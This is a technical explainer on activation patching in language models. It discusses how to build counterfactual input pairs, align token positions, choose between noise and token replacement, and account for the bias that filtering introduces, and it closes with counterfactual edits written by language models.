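# Counterfactual inputs and token alignment for activation patching on natural text

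## What an activation patching experiment needs from its inputs

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model on one text, replaces one of its internal vectors with the vector from the same part of the model on a second text, and measures how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts whose function a person can state. It is also called interchange intervention, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists resample ablation, causal mediation analysis and causal tracing as other names. The paper advises against "causal tracing" because the term has also come to mean one particular variant.

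Activation patching experiments usually use pairs of short sentences that researchers wrote for the purpose, but ordinary text, such as a news report or a forum post, does not come in pairs.

### Tokens, positions and vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's place in the sequence is its position. The number of tokens in a word depends on the model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

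Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions, and each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP works on each position separately and computes new features from the information already there. Both add their results to the residual stream, the vector that each position carries from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts each position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits at the final position give the prediction for the next token. An activation is any intermediate value in this process, such as the residual stream at layer 10 and position 3, or the output of one attention head.

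### Three runs and a number

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate patching with the pair "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Suppose that the tokenizer gives each city one token, so that both texts have five. Let the Paris sentence be the clean input, with the answer "France", and the Rome sentence the counterfactual input, with the answer "Italy". The experiment then takes three runs:

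1. In the clean run, the model processes the Paris sentence and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the counterfactual run, the model processes the Rome sentence and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Rome sentence again, but at one chosen layer and position the stored Paris activation overwrites the one that the model has just computed. Everything downstream then runs as normal.

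If the third run outputs "France" where the second output "Italy", the patched activation carried enough of the information distinguishing Paris from Rome to change the answer. Each patch tests only one activation, so researchers repeat the patch across layers and positions and plot the results as a map.

The output needs a measure $M$. A common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "France" minus "Italy". A component that raises the scores of all country names alike cancels out of it. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, write the effect for a connection between two components, and the same form serves for any activation $a$:

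$$\text{effect} = M(x \mid a = a_{x'}) - M(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input of the run that receives the patch and $x'$ is the input that supplies the value. Some invented numbers: the logit difference is +4 on the Paris sentence and −3 on the Rome sentence, and patching the residual stream at the first position of an early layer brings the Rome run up to +2.6. The effect is 5.6. To judge whether that is large, one divides by the distance between the two unpatched runs:

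$$R = \frac{M(x \mid a = a_{x'}) - M(x)}{M(x') - M(x)} = \frac{2.6 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = 0.8$$

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise this way, so that 0 means no change from the counterfactual run and 1 means full restoration. The ratio can fall outside this range, and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, leaves it unclipped. It also replaces the single-token logits with the summed log-probability of the whole answer, because a number can span several tokens, as can most answers in ordinary text. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use the same ratio with only the logit of the clean answer. They call it faithfulness, but circuit research also uses that word for a different quantity, defined below.

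The logit difference can give a patch partial credit just for damaging the model. With the invented numbers, a patch that damages the model so badly that "France" and "Italy" get equal logits has a logit difference of 0 and scores 3/7, or about 0.43, even though it carried no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and recommend checking the individual logits. They still trust the logit difference most when measures disagree.

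### Breaking and restoring

The patch above restores the clean answer in the counterfactual run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They call the reverse noising, where we run the clean input and overwrite one activation with its counterfactual value to see whether the right answer breaks. Denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The same formula applies to noising, with $x$ and $x'$ exchanged. If the Rome activation pulls the Paris run from +4 down to +0.5, the effect is −3.5 and the normalised effect is −3.5/−7, or 0.5. This is consistent with the earlier 0.8 because the two patches test different properties of the activation.

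A toy circuit shows how much the results of restoring and breaking components can differ. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if both A and B have their clean values. Breaking either one spoils the answer, but restoring only A has no effect because B still has its counterfactual value. Now suppose C needs only one of the two. Restoring either one recovers the answer, but breaking only one has no effect because the other is still clean. Backup heads in real models resemble this second case, since they take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. In one result that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component was still visible but looked much less important than it was.

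A clean activation from late in the model already contains the results of earlier computation in the clean run, so a high score from restoring it does not show that the relevant computation happens at that point in the model.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formalizes activation patching as an interchange intervention. The model receives a "base" input, and chosen variables inside it are set to the values they would have had on a "source" input. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, such as "identify the city, then look up its country", and assigns each of its variables to a set of activations. If the activations assigned to the city variable do hold it, swapping them should change the model's answer exactly as changing the variable changes the algorithm's, and the researcher can test this prediction. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share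 of swaps on which the model and algorithm agree.

More often researchers collect the activations and connections with large effects into a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out the task. Haklay and colleagues define a circuit as a minimal subgraph, though Heimersheim and Nanda observe that most work doesn't claim to have found the smallest one. Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness by leaving it intact, replacing everything outside it, and comparing the result with the full model. Haklay and colleagues compute faithfulness as the ratio $M(\text{circuit})/M(\text{full model})$. If the metric $M$ is logit difference, a circuit that keeps a difference of 3.4 out of 4 scores 0.85. They prefer a stricter version, which checks whether the circuit and the model produce the same next token. Both versions need replacement values for everything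 outside the circuit, and when those values come from a second text, that text must meet the same requirements as it would for a single patch.

### What the second text has to supply

Overwriting an activation that has the same value in both runs has no effect, however much the model depends on that component. This is true at every position before the first changed token, because information moves only forwards. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* shows this on GPT-2 Small with the indirect object task, in which the model has to name the recipient. The two input sentences differ only in whether John or Mary hands over a bag. Patching has no effect before the changed name. In early layers the effect is at the changed name, and around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the final token. Nanda cautions that these results show where the information about the name is, but not what the model computes with it.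 They also don't show how the model determines that a name should come next, because both sentences call for one.

The Paris and Rome pair has the same limitation. The parts of the model that register that the text is English, or that a country should follow "capital of", work much the same way in both runs, so patching them barely moves the logit difference. Finding those parts requires changing something else in the prompt. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda propose an Italian translation to locate where the model represents the language and "The Louvre is in" to locate where it represents the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would locate the parts that select which attribute to recall. Each change makes a different experiment, which is why Wong and colleagues write that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task".

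An activation is also identified by its layer and position. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the patch is $h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')$, where $h$ is the residual stream, $\ell$ the layer and $t$ the position. Because $t$ is the same on both sides, the patch makes sense only if token $t$ plays the same role in both texts, as it does when position 1 is the city and position 5 is "of". Zhang and Nanda therefore swap key words for similar ones of equal token length, and *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how a Gemma model learns a task from examples in its prompt, describes identical token counts as "an important constraint" on the choice of counterfactuals.

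Patching every position at once does not get around this. Overwriting the whole residual stream at one layer reproduces the source run from that layer on, so the score is 1 at every layer and the map shows no difference between layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives this as its reason for patching the residual stream at a single position.

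A patching experiment needs a second text that changes the feature under study, and with it the model's behaviour, but keeps everything else the same. It also needs a rule that pairs each patched position in one text with the position that has the same role in the other.

### An ordinary sentence

A travel blog might contain the text "The Colosseum was shut when we got there, so we walked down to the Tiber, ate too much carbonara and spent our last evening in". A good model will probably continue it with "Rome", and a researcher might want to know how the model produces that answer.

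The sentence has no counterfactual partner, so we have to make one. If we only replace "Colosseum" with "Louvre", the model may still predict "Rome", because the Tiber and the carbonara still suggest it. If the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" falls only from 4 to 3.5, the denominator of the normalised effect is 0.5, and a patch that changes the output by 0.2 for some unrelated reason gets a score of 0.4. (*Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports that none of its samples had a gap below one millionth, which rules out division by zero but not small gaps.) Changing the river and the dish as well would move the prediction, but the pair would then differ in three places, and an effect could come from any of them. The original sentence also doesn't supply a wrong answer, since "Paris" came from the edit. For many next tokens in running text, such as a comma or "the", it is hard to say what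 the wrong answer would be.

Some data already come in pairs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt as its two inputs. This supplies a second text, but the two answers can differ in wording, content and length at once. The library leaves path patching at the level of token positions to future work.

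The second requirement fails on the same edit. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in the Llama model above. Suppose "Louvre" takes two.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The | Colosseum (1/4) | (2/4) | (3/4) | (4/4) | was | shut | when |
| Counterfactual | The | Louvre (1/2) | (2/2) | was | shut | when | we | got |

From position 4 on, no token lines up with its counterpart. A patch at position 6 replaces the vector for "was" with the vector for "when". The code still runs without an error and returns a number that looks like any other patching result. Counting positions from the end of the text would align everything after the name, but four positions would still have to take their values from two.

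Templates only partly avoid this problem. The prompts in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* follow a rigid format, but the two prompts in a pair often differ in length because some sums of money and spans of time take more tokens than others. The study therefore needed a map between token positions. Haklay and colleagues describe the same problem in sentences like "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", where another example replaces "war" with the longer "Black Plague".

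The simplest response is to discard inputs that do not align. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from damaged prompts, patches only prompts with replaced or misspelt words. Its other kinds of damage, dropped words and inserted distractors, change the token count and make "position-aligned patching impossible". It also excludes any remaining pair whose two versions differ in tokenised length. Discarding pairs matters little when a template can produce more, although it selects for words that the tokenizer happens to split into equal numbers of tokens. The sentence from the travel blog has no such replacement, so discarding it means giving up on the text that the researcher set out to explain.

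## Making the counterfactual input by rule, template or noise

The sentence from the travel blog had no counterfactual input to pair with it and no wrong answer. Researchers who write their own prompts get both by following a rule. They fill the slots of a template to make the clean input, then change one or more slots to make the counterfactual. The choice of slots to change determines what patching can find, as illustrated by two tasks that Zhang and Nanda take from earlier circuit studies.

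### Refilling the names

In the indirect object task of Wang and colleagues (2023), the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and the correct continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues found a circuit of attention heads that performs this task in GPT-2 Small, and Zhang and Nanda use it as their point of comparison. Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John" and attend to the first. Name mover heads are active at the last token and copy the name they attend to into the prediction. S-inhibition heads largely determine which name that is. Negative name mover heads lower the correct name's score.

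There are at least three ways to make the second text:

| Edit | Counterfactual input | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Change the second "John" to "Mary" | When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to | Both opening names, and the fact that one name occurs twice |
| Replace both opening names | When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to | The name of the giver |
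| Replace all three names | When Alice and Bob went to the office, Carol gave a book to | Only the frame |

The first edit changes the right continuation to the other name, "John". (Nanda's pair in the previous section also swapped the answer.) A head that detects only that some name occurs twice gives much the same output in both runs, so patching will tend to miss it. The other two edits remove the repetition and bring in unrelated names. The counterfactual then has no single right answer, because Alice and Bob are equally good recipients.

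Zhang and Nanda tried the first two edits on 500 sentences each. They restored the clean output of one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. With the swap, and with logit difference as the metric, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the three name movers and neither duplicate token head. With new opening names, they detected all three name movers, both negative name movers and no other heads.

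The heads' functions explain much of this. Restoring an S-inhibition head in the run with Alice and Bob directs the name movers back to the position of the recipient's name, but that name is now "Bob", so the score of "Mary" does not rise. Only a head whose output carries "Mary" itself can raise it. In the swapped sentence, "Mary" is still available, so restoring a head that redirects attention is enough to bring the answer back. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several edits wherever a prompt has more than one key token. I'd recommend this more strongly for this task, since either edit alone would miss most of one class of heads that the other finds.

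Replacing all three names removes the most information, which makes negative name movers hard to detect if we measure the probability of the right answer. The probability of "Mary" is about 0.48 in the clean run, 0.03 after the swap and 0.0005 with three unrelated names. Restoring a negative name mover lowers this probability, but after either edit it is already close to zero. Probability missed both negative heads with three unrelated names and one of them with the swap. The logit difference has no lower bound, and it detected both heads under both edits.

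Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that using a random name also changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over the random one. Their benchmark therefore fixes the counterfactual for every input, so that all methods use the same pairs.

All three edits keep "gave a book to", so none of them can show why the model predicts a name next instead of "the" or "his".

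### Changing the start year to 01

The greater-than task, from Hanna and colleagues (2023), uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". The model should continue with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda use only years that the tokenizer splits into two pairs of digits, here 17 and 45, and replace "war" only with single-token nouns. The counterfactual changes the last two digits of the start year to 01. They compute the logit difference by adding up the logits of all two-digit years above the original start year and subtracting the logits of those below it.

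Changing 1745 to 1701 removes a constraint on the end year without adding an opposite one. The valid endings are 46 to 99 after 1745 and 02 to 99 after 1701, so every correct answer to the clean input is also correct for the counterfactual. The two inputs differ only in this lower bound. Both contain the same century, noun and construction "lasted from … to", so patching between them cannot show how the model determines that two digits should follow or that the sentence is about a span of time.

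The strength of the edit also depends on the war's start year. If the war began in 1745, the edit makes 44 wrong endings (02 to 45) right. If it began in 1703, the edit makes only two right, so the clean and counterfactual runs will hardly differ. A normalised effect from such a prompt has a small denominator, as with the travel-blog sentence, even though the template is regular.

### Noise in place of a second text

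Both tasks depend on finding a replacement with the right meaning and the right number of tokens. Gaussian noise needs no replacement. The researcher runs the same text again and adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, the vectors that enter the first layer:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu)$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. Zhang and Nanda follow earlier work in setting $\nu$ to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings in the dataset, which is large enough to obscure the word. The researcher then restores clean activations one at a time, as in any denoising experiment. Meng and colleagues introduced this variant in 2022 as "causal tracing".

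Adding noise makes alignment easy in ordinary text. If we added noise to the four tokens of "Colosseum" in the travel-blog sentence, both runs would have the same length and each token would line up with itself. But the noised run has no right answer of its own, so the logit difference lacks its second term. Zhang and Nanda used the wrong answer from the matching token replacement, but ordinary text has no matching replacement. We would have to choose a wrong answer by hand or use a measure that doesn't need one, such as the KL divergence from the clean output (how far apart two probability distributions are). Noise on one word also leaves the other clues to "Rome" untouched.

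### Where noise and token replacement disagree

Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on five tasks. They chose each replacement so that the second text could also have been a clean input. For factual recall, they assembled 145 pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and used each pair in both directions. For the indirect object task, they swapped the second name for one method and added noise to that same token for the other.

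| Task | Model | How the results differ |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | GPT-2 XL | Noise gives a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16. With replacement the peak hardly stands out. |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | Measured by probability, replacement detects three of four S-inhibition heads and noise two. Only noise detects a duplicate token head. |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | Only two heads appear under both methods on every measure. |
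| Completing Python documentation | A four-layer model without MLPs | Measured by logit difference, noise marks seven helpful heads at the last token and replacement four. |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J | For addition and subtraction, replacement gives the sharper peak, by up to four times. For multiplication the two nearly match. |

The factual recall result matters most because an influential claim depends on it. Meng and colleagues used noise to argue that the model looks up facts in early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored sets of neighbouring MLP layers at that token, including sets of five. The peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement, depending on the number of layers restored together. The arithmetic result showed the opposite pattern, so we cannot correct for noise by assuming it always exaggerates the effect.

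In the greater-than task, noise gave contradictory results for head 6.1 (layer 6, head 1), which appears to harm the task when measured by logit difference and to help it when measured by probability. Replacement gave much clearer results, identifying four heads that earlier circuit studies had also found. Those studies used the same change to 01, though, so part of this agreement may come from the shared counterfactual.

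Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information. No training text ever produced an embedding like the noised one, so later layers may receive inputs on which they behave abnormally. Their evidence comes from the indirect object task:

- On clean prompts the name movers give an average of 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". After the swap they attend in the same way, with the roles of the two names exchanged. Under noise they divide their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".
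- Restoring the S-inhibition heads brings the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after the swap, which is full recovery. Under noise the same repair reaches only 0.49.
- Head 0.10, in the first layer, attends from the second "John" to the first and helps with the task. Under noise this pattern largely disappears, and patching marks the head as harmful.

The divided attention is weak evidence on its own, because a model working normally might also attend to both names if it lacked information about which one occurs twice. The failed repair is harder to explain that way, because the S-inhibition heads should supply exactly the information that the noise removed. Still, this evidence comes from one task in one small model. Zhang and Nanda call it tentative and explicitly do not claim that results from noise are illusory. The paper's experiments only restore clean activations, and its largest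 model has six billion parameters.

They recommend token replacement whenever possible, and noise when tokens do not align or no similar token exists, which is often the case in ordinary text. A researcher who uses noise for that reason has no token replacement result to compare it with.

### Filling templates from a dataset

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that fills templates from a table the user already has, so the templates don't need their own word lists. The user writes a clean prompt, a clean answer, and a counterfactual version of each, with column names in the slots. If each row of the table names two landmarks and their cities, the clean template could be "{landmark} is in the city of" and the counterfactual "{other_landmark} is in the city of".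 The library fills both for each row and tokenizes them. The table must already contain the values for the counterfactual, so the library automates the pairing more than the invention of counterfactuals.

Rows from a real table will produce prompts of different lengths. This matters for the library's default discovery method, which estimates the effects of many patches at once from gradients. At each position it subtracts one run's activation from the other's and multiplies the difference by the gradient of the output measure. If the positions do not correspond, the subtraction compares unrelated words. CircuitKIT offers three settings:

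- `filter` drops every pair whose two halves do not align. This is the default when a tokenizer is present.
- `pad_question` inserts neutral tokens into the question part of the counterfactual until the lengths match, which is a form of position alignment and has problems of its own.
- `none` leaves the pairs as they are.

Seth and colleagues prefer dropping a pair to padding or truncating it, to keep spurious signal out of the scores. The library also grades a dataset before the user uses any computing time on it. It checks token counts, whether each answer is a single token, how often the model already answers correctly, and whether the logit difference is large enough. A red verdict means the data is unsuitable. One of the library's sixteen built-in tasks, which tests instruction following, is available only for evaluation because it has "no natural contrastive pair".

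For users who have only clean text, CircuitKIT can generate the counterfactual inputs by rule. One rule replaces a named entity with another of the same type. Another replaces a content word with a single-token word of the same part of speech, and a third reverses who does what to whom. Seth and colleagues call these edits answer-changing because that is their purpose, but an edit can leave the answer unchanged. On the travel-blog sentence, the first rule might turn "Colosseum" into "Louvre" and leave "Rome" as the best answer. The second might turn "shut" into "open", which has no bearing on the city. The library lets users add checks on the edited pairs, including one for how much the edit changes the model's behaviour, and they would also have to discard any edit that fails such a check.

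### What length filters remove

Filtering makes each remaining comparison cleaner, but it can bias the average over them because a word's token length correlates with other properties, especially how common the word is. Tokenizers tend to give frequent strings a single token, so filtering names by token length favours common English ones. For example, Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 indirect object sentences from 166 first names, each a single token in every model they test.

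An invented example shows how this changes a result. Suppose we have 100 pairs from an indirect object template and two attention heads, A and B. Head A copies one-token names well and longer names badly, while B works equally well on both. Suppose also that we could measure the normalised effect on every pair, aligned or not.

| Names exchanged in the pair | Pairs | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
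| One token each | 60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Two tokens each | 10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Different lengths | 30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| **All pairs** | **100** | **0.60** | **0.65** |

A length filter removes the 30 pairs in the third row. The measurements for the remaining pairs stay the same, but the average for A rises to (60 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.30)/70, or about 0.73, and A now looks more important than B. If we allow only one-token names, as many templates do, the same measurements give A an average of 0.80.

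In general, if $p$ is the share of pairs that the filter drops and $\bar e$ is an average effect, then

$$\bar e_{\text{kept}} - \bar e_{\text{all}} = p\,(\bar e_{\text{kept}} - \bar e_{\text{dropped}})$$

In the example this is 0.3 × (0.73 − 0.30), or about 0.13. The bias is small if the filter drops few pairs or if the dropped pairs behave like the others. Researchers can easily report how many pairs the filter drops. They can't check whether the patching effect is similar on the dropped pairs, because those are the pairs they can't patch by position. But they can compare the model's accuracy and logit difference on kept and dropped pairs, since neither requires alignment. A large gap in either would suggest that the patching effect may differ too.

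Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, filtered on both length and signal strength. They studied whether models infer what a drug does from its ending, as "-cillin" suggests an antibiotic. Each set has four versions of a name: the original ("ampicillin"), one with an invented stem ("dimicillin"), one with an invented ending, and one with both invented ("dimiglimto"). They patched activations from a version with one real part into the run with the fully invented name. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, restoring the stem had little effect, while restoring the ending had strong effects, first at the last token of the name in roughly layers 2 to 10 and then at the final token of the prompt in later layers.

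These results come from 168 sets over 56 endings, whereas the full study covers 653 drugs. The study kept a set only if its four names had the same number of tokens, its four prompts did too, and the real name raised the probability of the target answer by more than 0.1 over the fully invented one. Mo and colleagues do not report how many sets each filter removed. But elsewhere in the study, with a slightly stricter test at the same threshold, they found no reliable signal for 384 of the 653 drugs when OLMo answered multiple-choice questions. The signal filter is defensible, since a patch has nothing to restore without a signal, but it limits the map to drug names to which the model responds differently than it does to nonsense. For OLMo, those may be a minority.

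The length filter could also make endings look more important than they are by removing famous drugs. Invented words usually break into several tokens, so a famous drug with a one-token name would be hard to match. Mo and colleagues found that OLMo relies less on the ending for drugs that are frequent in its training data, at least in the multiple-choice task. However, they found no significant association between how a name splits into tokens and how much the model relies on its ending. I find that fairly reassuring, although it concerns the model's answers and is not direct evidence about the patching effects.

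### Keeping only correct answers

Many studies also drop the inputs that the model gets wrong. The usual reason, given by Mueller and colleagues, is that a mechanistic analysis means little unless the model can generally do the task, including on the counterfactual inputs. Dropping these inputs also makes the denominator of the normalised effect less likely to be tiny, because if the model answers both texts correctly and the two answers differ, the logit difference is positive in one run and negative in the other.

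If we keep only the sentences a model completes correctly, the result describes only the model's successes. Different models can also end up with different data. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 0.5B completed 99% of the indirect object sentences correctly and the much larger Llama-3.1 8B only 69%. Filtering would remove almost a third of the sentences for Llama and almost none for Qwen, so a difference between their circuits could come from the sentences.

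Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the strictest filter among these studies in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They test whether a model continues a five-word opening, such as "The keys near the cabinet", with "is" or "are". One text in each pair has a singular subject and the other has a plural subject. They patch with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks an activation down into many features, and exchange a few of those features between the runs.

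Besides equal length, they require all five word boundaries to fall at the same token positions in both texts and the tokens after the subject to be identical. The travel-blog sentence shows why one might want this. If an edit shortened the landmark by two tokens and lengthened the river by two, the pair would pass a filter on total length, even though every word between the landmark and the river would be two positions off.

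For Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues started with 1,984 pairs. They kept a pair only if its boundaries aligned, the model answered both texts correctly, and an autoencoder reproduced the activations well enough to keep the model's top prediction the same and its output distribution nearly the same. 337 pairs (17%) passed. Further checks on the autoencoder features reduced these to 320 and then to 252, but those losses are unrelated to the texts. In the formula above, $p$ is 0.83 for the first stage, so most of any difference between kept and dropped pairs would carry over into the average.

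For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues report the alignment check separately, and 120 of 128 inputs passed it. The remaining checks, including the one for right answers, cut the number to 64 and changed the composition of the set. The design had 32 inputs for each combination of singular and plural in the subject and in the second noun ("cabinet" in the example). Of the 64 that remain, 42 have a plural second noun and only 22 a singular one. Zhang and colleagues correct for this imbalance by giving the four combinations equal weight when they average, but this cannot replace missing words, and 9 of the 32 noun pairs have no inputs left.

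## Counterfactual texts written by a language model

A simple rule can replace one landmark with another, but the travel-blog sentence contains three clues to "Rome", and finding them takes some understanding of the text. A language model can find and replace them. Asked for the smallest edit that makes "Paris" the natural last word, it might write "The Louvre was shut when we got there, so we walked down to the Seine, ate too many crêpes and spent our last evening in". This version replaces all three clues and also changes "much" to "many" to agree with "crêpes", a correction that a simple rule would have missed. But a model that is free to make necessary corrections the researcher didn't ask for can also make unnecessary changes.

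Most research on counterfactual edits by language models compares only a model's outputs on the original and edited texts. We can learn from it how well language models write counterfactuals, but not what happens when researchers use the resulting pairs for activation patching.

### From the prompt to an accepted pair

For one text, the procedure looks like this:

1. The researcher names the feature to change, its new value, and what has to stay the same.
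2. A language model, here called the editor, receives the text and an instruction to make the smallest edit that produces the new value.
3. The model under study processes both texts. If its answer stays the same, the pair fails.
4. A fluency check removes broken sentences. One measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. A token count then shows whether the positions can line up.
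5. The researcher discards the failures and reports how many there were, since this selection can bias an average just as a length filter can.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model's answer changes after an edit intended to make the text fit the opposite label. The same model classifies the original text, edits it, and classifies the edited version. The texts are film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and items from e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another.

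The model was asked for the edit in three ways. The plain prompt names the target label. In the same-chat version, the request follows the first classification in the same conversation. In the words-first version, the model lists the words that caused its label and then changes only words from that list. The table gives the percentage of edits that changed the model's own label.

| Model | Reviews: plain | Same chat | Words first | e-SNLI: plain | Same chat | Words first |
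|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3B | 43.7 | 47.7 | 46.2 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
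| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 85.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 93.5 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 92.0 |

Whether an edit succeeds depends more on the size of the editing model than on the prompt. Each doubling in model size is associated with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher. All ten models belong to the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

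The words-first prompt gave the closest edits in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. In the paper's sample answers, the plain prompt turns "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which is three words shorter and no longer mentions an audience. The words-first answer ends in "managed to engage the audience" and is eleven words long, like the original.

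Kalyvas and colleagues write that the words-first prompt makes the edits less successful, but the results in their table are mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, it changed the label more often in 11 combinations and less often in 9, and those 9 include every combination with a Qwen model of 14B or more. For Qwen 72B on reviews, the words-first edits stayed closer to the original (0.89 against 0.78 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the success rate fell from 94% to 83%. For Llama 70B on reviews, they were both closer and more successful. If the trade-off seen with Qwen 72B is common, discarding every edit that leaves the label unchanged will favour edits that change too much.

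Because the same model writes the edits and classifies the text, a low rate of changed classifications can mean either that the edits were bad or that the classification barely responds to the text. For patching, a large model can write the edits for a small one, as long as the answer is checked with the small model.

The check also compares the model's two answers only with each other, not with the correct answer. In one of the paper's samples, the model answers yes when asked whether "An animal is running outside" supports a statement about a dog chasing a ball. Replacing "animal" with "cat" changes the answer to no, and the edit counts as a success even though the first answer was wrong.

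In an older study, *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2 models of 7B to 70B and found no benefit from size. But they judged the edits by how much these helped as training data for small classifiers, so the two findings can both be right. Their results with GPT-3.5 suggest caution on difficult tasks. The model classified sentiment with about 93% accuracy, and its edits raised the small classifiers' scores by about 11 points. On a hard dataset about relations between entities, it scored only 22%, and its edits lowered their scores by 4 points. Many of the bad edits that Li and colleagues examined by hand were fluent sentences whose new label didn't fit, so a fluency check would pass them. For instance, GPT-3.5 changed a flight that "departs from" an airport into one that "arrives at" it, then named the roles of flight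 and airport in the wrong order.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

The film reviews and e-SNLI items come with passages that human annotators marked as evidence for the label. Even for the largest Llama and Qwen models, only 44% to 61% of the edits fell inside these passages. Some of the remaining edits may have been necessary, since the annotators may not have marked everything that matters, but many changed text that people considered irrelevant.

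*Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, to describe the problem. In its main example, the concepts of food, service, ambiance and noise influence what a restaurant review says. These concepts share background causes, so they tend to vary together. A language model trained on many reviews may therefore make a review more positive about the food as well when asked to make it more positive about the service.

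A language model asked to change one concept in a text may change another instead. For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," an edit to the service should give "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." Gat and colleagues call "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" a misspecified counterfactual because it removes the ambiance and leaves the service unchanged. To prevent such errors, their prompts name the concepts that have to stay fixed. When they collected edits as training data, they also trained a small classifier for each concept and dropped edits in which it detected a change in the wrong one. The same filter would work for patching pairs if the researcher can list the concepts in advance.

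Which concepts should stay fixed depends on the question. In another of their examples, a patient writes to a doctor about a severe cough, a sore throat and a dulled sense of taste, and a classifier suggests a diagnosis. One disease causes both the cough and the dulled taste. A different disease causes a sore throat, and heavy coughing can cause one too. A researcher wants to know how the cough affects the diagnosis and asks GPT-4 to rewrite the message with a milder cough.

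The loss of taste is a confounder. It varies with the cough because they share a cause, but the cough doesn't produce it, so it should stay the same. The sore throat is a mediator, something through which the cough can have an effect. For the direct effect, the prompt includes an instruction to keep the sore throat fixed too, so that only the description of the cough changes. For the total effect, the prompt mentions that the cough could influence the throat and leaves any change to GPT-4. One of the two resulting texts had a milder sore throat, and the other had about the same pain as before.

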